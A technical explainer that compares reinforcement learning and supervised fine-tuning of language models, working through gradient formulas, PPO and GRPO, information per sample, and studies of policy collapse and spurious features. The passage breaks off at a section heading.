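# Why reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models can fail where supervised fine-tuning succeeds

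## How the two methods learn from a task

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it on much less material for purposes such as solving mathematics problems or following instructions. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning fine-tuning (RL). In SFT, the developer supplies worked answers, and training raises their probability. In RL, the developer supplies only a way to score answers. The model generates its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above average.

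Much of the recent progress in machine reasoning came from RL. On some tasks, however, SFT reaches a good solution while RL, applied to the same model, stalls, settles on a poor solution or ends up producing only one kind of answer. The difference between the two training objectives explains part of this.

### The two objectives

A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion.

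SFT takes a prompt together with a given answer $y^*$ and minimises minus the log-probability of that answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\ln \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Each token in the answer adds a term to the sum, and that term is large when the model assigned the token a low probability.

RL maximises the expected score, or reward, of answers drawn from the policy:

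$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The reward $r$ may come from a second network trained on human preferences or from a simple rule, such as a check of the final number in a mathematics problem. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole answer as a single action, so each prompt is a one-step game. Sampling an answer is not differentiable, so policy gradient methods estimate the gradient of $V$ from samples. They draw some answers, called *rollouts*, and average $A \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over them, where $A$ is the *advantage*, the rollout's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward.

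*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) expresses SFT and several RL algorithms in a common form, in which each update is a coefficient times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. SFT takes answers from a fixed dataset and always uses a coefficient of 1, while RL takes answers from the policy and uses a coefficient that depends on the score. The rest of the explanation follows from these two differences.

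### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Rollouts are expensive to generate, so it is tempting to take several update steps on each batch of them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that this often changes the policy by a destructive amount. Their remedy, PPO, looks at the ratio $\rho$ between the probability of an action under the policy now and its probability when the batch was drawn, and maximises

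$$\mathbb{E}\,[\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A)]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action with positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty for changes that make the objective worse. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without any limit averaged −0.39. Those experiments used small networks, but clipping carried over to language models. At the start of each round, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order, so clipping cannot provide a gradient where the plain policy gradient is zero.

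PPO usually takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward. For a language model this network is about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the score normally arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO to do without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

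Every token of answer $i$ then receives the advantage $A_i$. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage is computed entirely by comparison with the other answers in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

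Most such training adds a *KL penalty*, $\beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model RL started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the policy. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss, with $\beta = 0.04$ in *DeepSeekMath*. The original PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, but it measured distance from the policy just before the update, which limits how far the policy moves in each update but not how far it moves in total. When all the rollouts for a prompt get the same score, the penalty is the only term in GRPO's loss that still has an effect for that prompt, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

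### One logit

The two methods differ even in the smallest possible example. Suppose a prompt has one right answer, with probability $p$, and one wrong answer. A single adjustable number $z$, the logit, sets the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$.

SFT shows the model the right answer and raises $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The slope of $\ln p$ is $p(1-p)/p = 1-p$. RL rewards the right answer with 1 and the wrong one with 0, so the expected reward is $p$ and its slope is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.001$, the SFT gradient is 0.999 and the expected RL gradient is 0.000999. The SFT gradient is largest when $p$ is near 0, whereas the expected RL gradient peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and falls toward 0 as $p$ approaches either 0 or 1.

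If $z$ moves at a speed equal to its gradient, SFT takes about 7.9 units of time to raise $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5, and RL takes about 1,013. RL spends nearly all of that time while $p$ is still tiny.

The same factor appears in networks of any size. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, compare the RL gradient $\nabla p$ with the maximum-likelihood gradient $\nabla \ln p = \nabla p / p$, where $p$ is the chance that the model solves the prompt. They expand the logarithm as

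$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla \ln p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

where pass@$k$ is, for a single prompt, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. The later terms carry the weight of rare successes, and dropping them costs little when $p$ is near 1 and almost everything when $p$ is near 0.

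Tajwar and colleagues use RL to approximately maximise the logarithm of the success probability. They divide the summed gradient of the correct rollouts by the number of correct rollouts instead of the number drawn, and report up to twentyfold gains over GRPO in test-time sampling efficiency. But with $N$ rollouts, their estimator recovers only the first $N$ terms of the logarithm's series, and it returns zero when no rollout succeeds. The logarithm gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves, but this doesn't help with prompts it never solves during training. SFT's real advantage is on those prompts, because its training data already includes the answers.

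At $p = 0.001$, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. In the other 98.4% of groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage and the policy gradient are zero too. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains this for GRPO. When a group does contain a success, GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps somewhat. In the one-logit example, the gradient from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards, which is 0.242 for a single success. Averaged over all groups, the gradient is a little under 0.004, about four times what it would be without the division but still some 260 times smaller than SFT's. It is also intermittent, with long runs of zero gradients between the occasional large ones.

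A larger learning rate would fix the example but not a real training run, where each batch mixes many prompts. A rate high enough to learn from the prompts with tiny gradients would make the updates from the others too large. Razin and colleagues argue that Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of the batch as a whole, and a prompt that contributed a negligible share of that gradient still does. They also prove a general bound that relates the size of a prompt's gradient to its *reward standard deviation*, the spread of the scores of the model's answers to that prompt.

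For a right-or-wrong reward that spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when the success rate is one half, and direct evidence shows that RL learns from questions near that rate. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used a small reasoning model and 2,147 mathematics questions that it already answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary RL on these questions moved the model's average on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%, while RL on the same number of questions with a success rate near one half raised it to 44.0%. The second set came from a harder collection, which could have explained the difference by itself. But the average also rose, to 44.5%, when the model trained on the original easy questions and had to continue from the opening of one of its own wrong attempts, chosen to bring its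 success rate close to one half.

The one-logit example favors SFT in one respect, because it has a single right answer, whereas a mathematics problem has countless correct write-ups. SFT raises the probability of the particular solution in the dataset, while RL raises the probability of any solution that passes the check. A model may assign a tiny probability to the dataset's solution and still solve the problem in a third of its attempts, which gives RL many correct samples to reinforce.

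### How much a score can tell

Information theory gives a second measure of the same gap. The essay *bits per sample*, on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's website, works it out for a one-token answer. A learner who gave the right answer probability $p$ gains $-\log_2 p$ bits from seeing it, so a less expected answer provides more information. A learner who finds out only whether a guess was right gains on average at most the entropy of a coin with bias $p$, which is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This never exceeds one bit, and at $p = 0.001$ it is about 0.011 bits, compared with almost 10 bits from seeing the answer.

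| Probability of the right answer | SFT gradient | Expected RL gradient | Chance that 16 rollouts include both a success and a failure | Bits from the right answer | Most bits from a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 1.6% | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 14.9% | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 81.5% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
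| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 81.5% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The difference grows with the length of the answer, because supervised fine-tuning learns from every token of a worked answer, while reinforcement learning gets one score for the whole answer. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman, Thinking Machines, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. Supervised learning yields a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens, but a policy gradient yields a constant number per rollout, however long the rollout is. This follows because a policy gradient update is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. Computing that gradient doesn't require the scorer, so the update can't contain more information about the scorer than the entropy of the advantage. If the starting policy never earns a reward, that entropy is zero and the policy learns nothing.

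Schulman's experiments fit the argument. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a network's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. An RL run with 32 rollouts on each of about 10,000 mathematics problems supplies at most about 320,000 bits. The model's smallest add-on has 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning. In SFT on larger datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind. This support is indirect, since RL might need little capacity only because the base model can already do most of what the task requires. Thinking Machines also limits the claim to policy gradients, because an RL algorithm that learned to predict its environment could get much more information from each episode.

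The bit count ignores how much of the information is relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, notes that RL often produces large gains within a few hundred steps and sometimes within ten, far faster than the bit count alone would suggest. It argues that most of the information in a worked answer concerns wording and nearly all of it is irrelevant to success at the task, whereas the single bit from a score is entirely about success. The essay offers no measurements, but the point is sound, and it explains how RL can be the faster method on a task that the model can already do some of the time. It does not solve RL's problem at $p = 0.001$, and the essay acknowledges that RL needs a base model with a reasonable success rate.

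### What makes a comparison fair

When the right answer to a prompt is an arbitrary six-digit code, one SFT example contains the code, while an RL policy that guesses evenly needs a million rollouts on average before its first reward. If SFT did better than RL on this task, we would learn very little about the learning algorithms, because SFT was given the answer that RL had to find. The same caveat applies to most comparisons of the two methods, since they seldom receive the same information even when the task is the same.

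Comparing SFT on worked answers with RL that ignores them can show a developer who has such answers what is lost by not using them. But a claim about the learning rules themselves needs a control in which both methods draw on the same source of data. The natural control is SFT on the model's own correct rollouts, known as rejection sampling fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* tested two versions of it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one using rollouts from the initial model throughout and the other using rollouts from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training, but the version with fresh rollouts did clearly better later. Both used the same gradient rule, so at least part of what people credit to RL comes from training on up-to-date samples.

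It also matters who wrote the answers used for SFT. They may come from a stronger model, in which case SFT is *distillation* and passes on that model's abilities along with the format of its solutions. The model that training starts from matters too. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, found that RL raised a Llama model's success rate on an altered card game from 8.97% to 15.38%, but the model had already gone through SFT. The figures therefore compare SFT followed by RL with SFT alone, and don't show what RL would have done from the base model. RL also has more settings to get wrong, such as the group size, the clipping range and the KL coefficient, so a run may fail because of poor tuning. Razin and colleagues used an existing benchmark with its default settings and adjusted the setup to make the comparison between the two methods fairer, which many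 papers don't do.

### Three kinds of failure

RL can fail in different ways. The simplest is that it has no *learning signal*. When all the rollouts for each prompt score the same, the advantages are zero, so the policy does not change from the base model and the reward curve is flat from the first step.

RL can also converge to a *constant policy*, which gives the same answer to every prompt, and still reach a high average reward. Suppose that 95% of prompts call for answer A and 5% for answer B. A policy that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.95, and RL finds it quickly because each shift towards A raises the reward on most prompts. By then the policy gives B with a probability of perhaps 0.001 even where B is right. Weighted by their share of the data, the B prompts contribute about 0.00005 to the RL gradient, whereas they would still contribute about 0.05 under SFT. A *partial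 policy* is a milder case that handles some kinds of prompt correctly and treats the rest alike. The essay *bits per sample* describes how this can happen when a simple habit competes with a more general method. The policy samples the habit often, so RL reinforces it and the general method becomes even rarer.

*Loss of variety* can occur when a prompt has several good answers. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.7. If each answer has its own logit and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected RL gradients on the correct answers' logits are 0.14 and 0.07. RL therefore raises the more likely answer's logit twice as fast, which widens its lead. SFT on a dataset with equal numbers of both correct answers would give gradients of 0.3 and 0.4, with the larger one on the rarer answer. Expected reward does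 not favor variety, since a policy that always gives the first answer scores as well as one that alternates. Adding a KL penalty breaks this tie, because the best policy is then a copy of the reference model reweighted by reward.

Researchers use the term *mode collapse* both for convergence to a constant policy and for loss of variety, which causes a lot of confusion. They can distinguish the two by sampling answers. A constant policy gives the same kind of answer to prompts that call for different ones, which lowers its reward. A policy that has lost variety may still answer every prompt correctly, so the problem is visible only when someone samples many answers to the same prompt and gets the same solution each time.

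## A rare feature in the prompt that decides the right answer

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) report a possible case of RL converging to a constant policy. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue the openings of film reviews. A detail of the prompt decided whether the continuation should be positive or negative, but on one of their six tasks the trained model appears to have written negative text regardless of that detail. They adapted the experiment from one that Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran with SFT in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, so the two papers allow an indirect comparison of RL and SFT.

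### Target features and spurious features

The *target feature* is the property of a prompt that decides which kind of answer earns reward. A *spurious feature* often accompanies the target feature but has no effect on the reward. In a task called score, every prompt opens with a rating out of ten. The target feature is a high rating, and the spurious feature is the word "review" after the rating. Suppose a model earns reward for positive text after "9/10 review:" and for negative text after "2/10:". Based on these prompts alone, either the number or the word could be deciding which text earns reward.

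Each prompt has both features, neither, only the spurious one or only the target one. Cruz and colleagues trained on the first three kinds and kept the target-only prompts for testing. They call the share of training prompts with only the spurious feature the *evidence* $p$, because only these prompts show that the spurious feature does not decide the reward. Prompts with both features and prompts with neither each make up $(1-p)/2$ of the training data. At $p = 0$ the two features always occur together in training, so a model can earn full reward by following either.

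The *extractability* of a feature is how easily a model can learn to detect it. Both papers measure it by minimum description length (MDL). They train a classifier to detect the feature on successively larger blocks of labelled examples, and count the bits needed to transmit the labels of each new block to someone who already has the classifier's predictions. If the classifier learns the feature from a few examples, this takes few bits. The target feature's relative extractability is the spurious feature's MDL divided by the target's MDL, so a ratio below 1 means that the spurious feature is easier to detect.

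Cruz and colleagues started from a copy of GPT-2 already trained on film reviews, because the original model tended to write positive text. The copy read a 16-token prompt and wrote 48 more tokens. A separate network scored how positive the whole text was, and the reward was high for positive text when the prompt contained the target feature and for negative text when it didn't. They trained the model on 51,200 rollouts in batches of 256, with a KL penalty, and tested evidence values of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5.

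They then looked for the smallest of these values at which the model earned a high reward on prompts with the spurious feature alone:

| Task | Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability of the target | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film_vs_movie | the word "film" instead of "movie" | an opening "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| score | a high rating | the word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 0.05 |
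| whitespace_count | an even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | an opening hyphen | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The harder the target feature was to detect, the more evidence the model needed. Cruz and colleagues created another task by swapping the two features of whitespace_count, so that the hyphen decided the reward and the number of spaces was spurious. The target was then 5.64 times as extractable as the spurious feature, and the model followed it even at $p = 0$.

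This part of the result agrees with the supervised study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that models needed less evidence as the relative extractability of the target rose. The rank correlations were −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, two earlier language models. Reliance on easy features is therefore not specific to RL. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two methods that learn from stored judgements of better and worse answers. When trained on data with weak and strong spurious correlations, no method was the most robust on every task.

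Newer models also pick up spurious features under RL. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, letting it search the web or run Python code. In one run, every factual question but no mathematics problem carried a tag resembling the label of a web index ($p = 0$). After training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it.

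Placing tags that suggested Python code on the mathematics problems in training had no comparable effect on factual questions. Yang and colleagues connect this to how much the model learned. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. All these runs used RL, so they don't compare it with SFT, but they show that the problem is not limited to GPT-2.

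### The failure on whitespace_count

The possible constant policy appeared in the task with the hardest target, whitespace_count. When the evidence was high, the reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features, which are the only training prompts that call for positive text. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model learned to behave as if the target feature were never present, and so always wrote negative text.

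Such a policy is right on all the prompts with neither feature and all those with the spurious feature alone. That is 75% of the training prompts at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.9$, which Cruz and colleagues did not test, it would be 95%. The four kinds of test prompt distinguish it from the two obvious alternatives:

| Policy | Both features | Neither | Spurious only | Target only | Share of training prompts it gets right |
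|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the target feature | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| Follow the spurious feature | right | right | wrong | wrong | $1-p$ |
| Always write negative text | wrong | right | right | wrong | $(1+p)/2$ |

The table also changes how to interpret the whitespace_count threshold above, where the model needed $p = 0.5$ to earn a high reward on prompts with the spurious feature alone. For film_vs_movie and score, a high reward on these prompts is a sign that the model has stopped following the spurious feature, but a model that always writes negative text also gets them right. On whitespace_count, the improvement on spurious-only prompts and the collapse on prompts with both features may therefore both come from the model always writing negative text, in which case it never learned to use the target feature at any level of evidence.

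Following the spurious feature earns more reward than always writing negative text when $1-p > (1+p)/2$, that is, when $p$ is below one third. Cruz and colleagues tested values on both sides of this threshold. A model that cannot count spaces would earn the most reward by following the hyphen at $p = 0.2$ and by ignoring the prompt at $p = 0.5$.

This is also a reason to doubt that RL caused the failure, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the model learns. A supervised classifier that couldn't detect the target feature would make the same switch at one third, since beyond that point most prompts with a hyphen require negative text. Cruz and colleagues chose the number of spaces because a model can hardly extract it. If GPT-2 can't detect it at all, SFT would have failed too.

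### How far the supervised results settle the matter

Cruz and colleagues note that Lovering and colleagues also saw more errors at high $p$, but much smaller ones. One explanation they offer is that RL is less likely than SFT to reach the optimal policy. They did not run SFT on their own tasks, so this explanation relies on comparing their results with those of the earlier paper.

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Four were the pre-trained language models BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, and the fifth was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The target features were grammatical rules, such as subject-verb agreement, and the spurious features were properties such as sentence length or the presence of a particular word. There were 20 pairs of features. Each training set started with 2,000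 sentences, and the evidence went up to 0.5, as it did in the RL experiments.

On sentences with both features, GPT-2's error rate stayed at roughly 0.6% or below and T5's at roughly 1.5%, whatever the evidence. But RoBERTa's reached about 30% in some cases, and the LSTM's about 60%. So SFT sometimes led to high error rates on these sentences, though not for GPT-2, the model both papers use.

The tasks differ in ways that favour SFT. Each of the four pre-trained models eventually learned all 20 target features to near-perfect accuracy, but there is no comparable evidence that GPT-2 could learn to count spaces. The supervised models also only had to choose between two labels, whereas the RL model had to write 48 tokens that another network would score highly.

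A set of toy tasks that both papers used allows a closer comparison. The prompt is a sequence of ten numbers, and the spurious feature is the presence of a 2. The target feature is one of four properties, the hardest of which is that the first number equals the last. Lovering and colleagues trained an LSTM to report whether the target was present. Cruz and colleagues used PPO to train a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to write five digits. They rewarded a rising sequence if the target was present and a falling one if it was absent. When the target was hard to extract and the evidence was high, the RL model's reward on prompts with both features again dropped sharply. The supervised LSTM ended up with high accuracy on prompts with both features for all four targets.

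So a supervised network can learn the hardest of these features, which makes it less plausible that the feature alone caused the failure. The comparison is still loose, because Lovering and colleagues used 200,000 training sequences and a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, while Cruz and colleagues used ten digits and a different kind of network.

Cruz and colleagues discarded every run that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers don't normally keep a model that training has made worse. Those prompts call for negative text, so this check would remove a run that learned to always write positive text but keep one that learned to always write negative text. The published averages therefore leave out the always-positive runs, and they don't show how often PPO failed.

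The constant policy is inferred from average rewards, and the paper shows no samples of the model's output to confirm it. Reading a few dozen continuations would settle that point. Testing whether RL was responsible would require fine-tuning the same GPT-2 on continuations with the right sentiment, for the same prompts and values of $p$, and keeping all the runs.

### A two-parameter illustration

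A constructed example shows how RL could fall into a constant policy that SFT would avoid, even when the model is able to detect the target. It is far simpler than GPT-2 and has only two adjustable numbers. The probability of positive text is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w\,t)}}$$

where $t$ is 1 if the target feature is present and 0 otherwise. The bias $b$ affects every prompt, and the feature weight $w$ affects only prompts with the target. The best policy has a very negative $b$ and a large positive $w$.

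Let the target be present in a share $f$ of the prompts and let $w$ start at 0, so that $q$ is the same for all prompts. If the right kind of text earns 1 and the wrong kind 0, the expected gradients are as follows, with numbers for $f = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$:

| | Feature weight $w$ | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| RL | $f\,q(1-q)$ = 0.001 | $(2f-1)\,q(1-q)$ = −0.008 |
| SFT | $f\,(1-q)$ = 0.1 | $f-q$ = +0.09 |

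The signal on the feature weight is a hundred times weaker under RL than under SFT, for the same reason as in the example with one logit. The two methods also move the bias in opposite directions. SFT raises it, because positive text is right for 10% of the prompts and the model writes it for only 1%. Until the model learns to use the feature, SFT moves $q$ towards $f$, the true share, and stops there. RL lowers the bias further, because writing less positive text earns more reward on nine prompts out of ten. This continues as long as the target is present in fewer than half of the prompts and the model treats all prompts alike. Lowering the bias also weakens the signal that could teach the model to tell the prompts apart.

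The example can represent extractability by how fast $w$ learns. Suppose $f = 0.25$, the share of prompts with both features when $p = 0.5$, and the model starts by writing positive text half the time. If $w$ learns as fast as $b$, RL lowers the probability of positive text on target prompts to about 37% before raising it again. If $w$ learns a tenth as fast, the probability falls to about 0.03%. Under SFT, it never drops below 25% in either case.

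The exact RL gradient would eventually lead the model back from 0.03%, but an actual run depends on sampling positive continuations. In a batch of 256 prompts, 64 would have the target feature, and the model would write positive text for one of them about once every 50 batches. The runs in Cruz and colleagues' experiment lasted 200 batches. The example thus reproduces their finding that a target that is both rare and hard is enough to cause a collapse, while either condition alone is not.

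The example leaves out two things that would have helped GPT-2. The sentiment score was continuous, so slightly less negative text earned slightly more on target prompts, which gave PPO something to reinforce even when no continuation was plainly positive. The KL penalty also pulled the policy back towards a starting model that produced both positive and negative text. The example therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but can't show that it caused GPT-2's failure.

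### Scarcity in the data and scarcity in the outputs

The RL gradient on the feature weight is small if either $f$ or $q$ is small. When $f$ is small, few prompts call for a certain answer, which weakens the signal under both supervised fine-tuning and RL because $f$ appears in both gradients. When $q$ is small, the model seldom gives that answer even where it is right, which weakens the signal only under RL. Under RL, a small $f$ also tends to make $q$ small, through the bias.

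In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, for example, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient would be readmitted. In the data, 22% of patients were readmitted. They first trained the model with SFT on reasoning written by a larger model, then with GRPO. They scored the results by macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight however rare one is.

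| Training | Macro-F1 on readmission |
|---|---|
| SFT on labels only | 0.630 |
| SFT on written reasoning | 0.620 |
| The same, then GRPO without balancing the classes | 0.586 |
| The same, then GRPO with equal numbers from each class | 0.652 |

Without balancing, the share of patients for whom the model predicted readmission fell to 6%, which is close to a constant policy. Zhou and colleagues had balanced the classes for SFT on written reasoning by repeating examples from the smaller class, so the drop from 0.620 to 0.586 reflects a change in both the method and the mix of classes. Since GRPO on balanced batches did better than SFT, the mix probably caused most of the drop.

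As on whitespace_count, the trouble came where the minority class was both rare and hard to recognise. Rarity alone didn't cause it. In another of their tasks, on legal contracts, the smallest of three classes made up only 11% of the data, and GRPO scored 0.857 without balancing and 0.851 with it. That task was much easier, with a macro-F1 of 0.817 after SFT on written reasoning.

The readmission model may even have been maximizing its reward, which counted correct predictions. If a discharge summary seldom makes readmission more likely than not, predicting "no" for nearly everyone gives the most correct predictions, and the low macro-F1 reflects a mismatch between the reward and the measure of success. SFT on unbalanced labels would teach the model to give each answer about as often as it is right for similar patients. On whitespace_count, the reward matched the goal because the target feature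 fully determined the right answer, and a constant policy at $p = 0.5$ missed the reward on a quarter of the prompts.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't correct for rarity in the data, because a kind of prompt that occurs ten times as often still contributes ten times as many groups. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and training sets of 4,000 prompts, each weighted heavily towards one domain. The mathematics-heavy set, for example, had 3,000 mathematics problems. The resulting models did well in their main training domain, but they did worse in the others than a model trained on a balanced set.

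Balancing the data does not help when the data already contains enough examples of an answer but the model rarely gives it. *VULPO* (2025), a study of RL for finding security flaws in program code, describes a task in which recognising a flaw is much harder than recognising that a patch has removed it. When the bonus for correctly identifying flaws was too small, the model drifted towards the easier answer that the code was safe. A larger bonus countered the drift, but one that was too large made detection worse overall. A bonus can strengthen the signal from a rare success, but it has no effect if the model never succeeds. Under GRPO, the bonus also has to multiply the advantage instead of the score. If every correct answer to a prompt scores 10 instead of 1 and every wrong one still scores 0, GRPO cancels the difference when it divides by the standard deviation.

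Correct outputs may be scarce even when the classes are perfectly balanced, as a test with a hidden rule suggests. For *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs Reinforcement Learning*, published by the analyst firm AIMultiple in March 2026, Sarı trained a 14-billion-parameter model to sort 800 invented loan applications into four decisions, with 200 applications for each. Any application from a founder who had worked at Google or Facebook had to go to manual review, whatever the company's finances, but the prompt didn't mention this rule. SFT reached 88.3% accuracy, and GRPO reached 43.3%, up from 33.8% before training. On the applications that the hidden rule decided, SFT scored 85.7% and GRPO 7.1%.

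After GRPO, the model used only two of the four decisions, which limits accuracy to 50% when the classes are equal in size. One of the two was rejection for financial risk, which the model had got right in 91.7% of cases before any training. GRPO probably failed because the model hardly ever proposed manual review for a company whose finances suggested a different decision, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. SFT also showed the model the correct decision, but this should have been only a modest advantage with four options. A model that chose evenly among them would have sampled the right one at least once in eight rollouts, the number Sarı used, for 90% of the applications.

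The numbers deserve little weight. Sarı did not tune the RL run and acknowledges that the task favoured SFT. The percentages also don't match the stated test size of 160 applications, 36 of them under the hidden rule. No whole number of correct answers out of 160 gives 88.3% or 43.3%, and none out of 36 gives 85.7% or 7.1%. The percentages would fit a test of 60 applications, 14 of them under the hidden rule, in which case GRPO's 7.1% would be one correct answer.

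## Prompts on which every sampled answer scores the same

In the loan-sorting test, the model hardly ever proposed manual review where the hidden rule required it, so for many applications its sampled answers probably all scored the same. Razin and colleagues proved a general result about this situation in their 2023 paper on vanishing gradients: a prompt adds almost nothing to the RL gradient when the answers the model is likely to give all earn about the same reward. They then tested how often this happens and how much it slows RL down.

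### The bound on the gradient

Let $\sigma(x)$ be the reward standard deviation of prompt $x$ under the current policy, and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. The theorem is

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can move the model's logits. In words, the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a factor that doesn't depend on the rewards, times the reward standard deviation to the power 2/3. The average reward does not appear on the right-hand side. A prompt whose likely answers all score −1 gets as little gradient as one whose likely answers all score 1, although the model has everything left to learn about the first and nothing about the second.

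An RL update moves probability from some answers to others. If all the likely answers earn the same reward, moving probability among them does not change the expected reward. A much better answer may exist, but while its probability is tiny, it adds little to the standard deviation of the reward or to the gradient.

The proof splits the answers by whether their rewards are within $c$ of the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers outside this range have a total probability of at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\sigma^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The other answers have nearly equal rewards and contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Choosing $c = \sigma^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$, and their sum is the bound, $6L\gamma\sigma^{2/3}$.

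This bound is loose. In the one-logit example at $p = 0.001$, with rewards of 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is 0.032 and $\sigma^{2/3}$ is 0.1, so the theorem allows a gradient of up to 0.6. The actual gradient is 0.001, which equals $\sigma^2$. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a tighter bound proportional to $\sigma$, but it is also well above the actual gradient here. The theorem therefore guarantees that the gradient vanishes as the spread of rewards shrinks to zero, but it poorly predicts how slow a particular run will be.

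Clipping doesn't help PPO here, because it has no effect at the start of each round. Razin and colleagues show that later in the round, PPO's gradient differs from the plain policy gradient by at most an amount proportional to how far the policy has moved since it generated the batch.

SFT has no such bound. Its gradient comes from the given answer alone and is not weighted by the policy's probability of giving that answer, so it need not become small until the SFT loss is close to its minimum.

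Adam doesn't restore the weak RL signal from a stalled prompt, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. It could if some parameters affected only that prompt, but all prompts share the network's weights.

### Seven text-generation tasks

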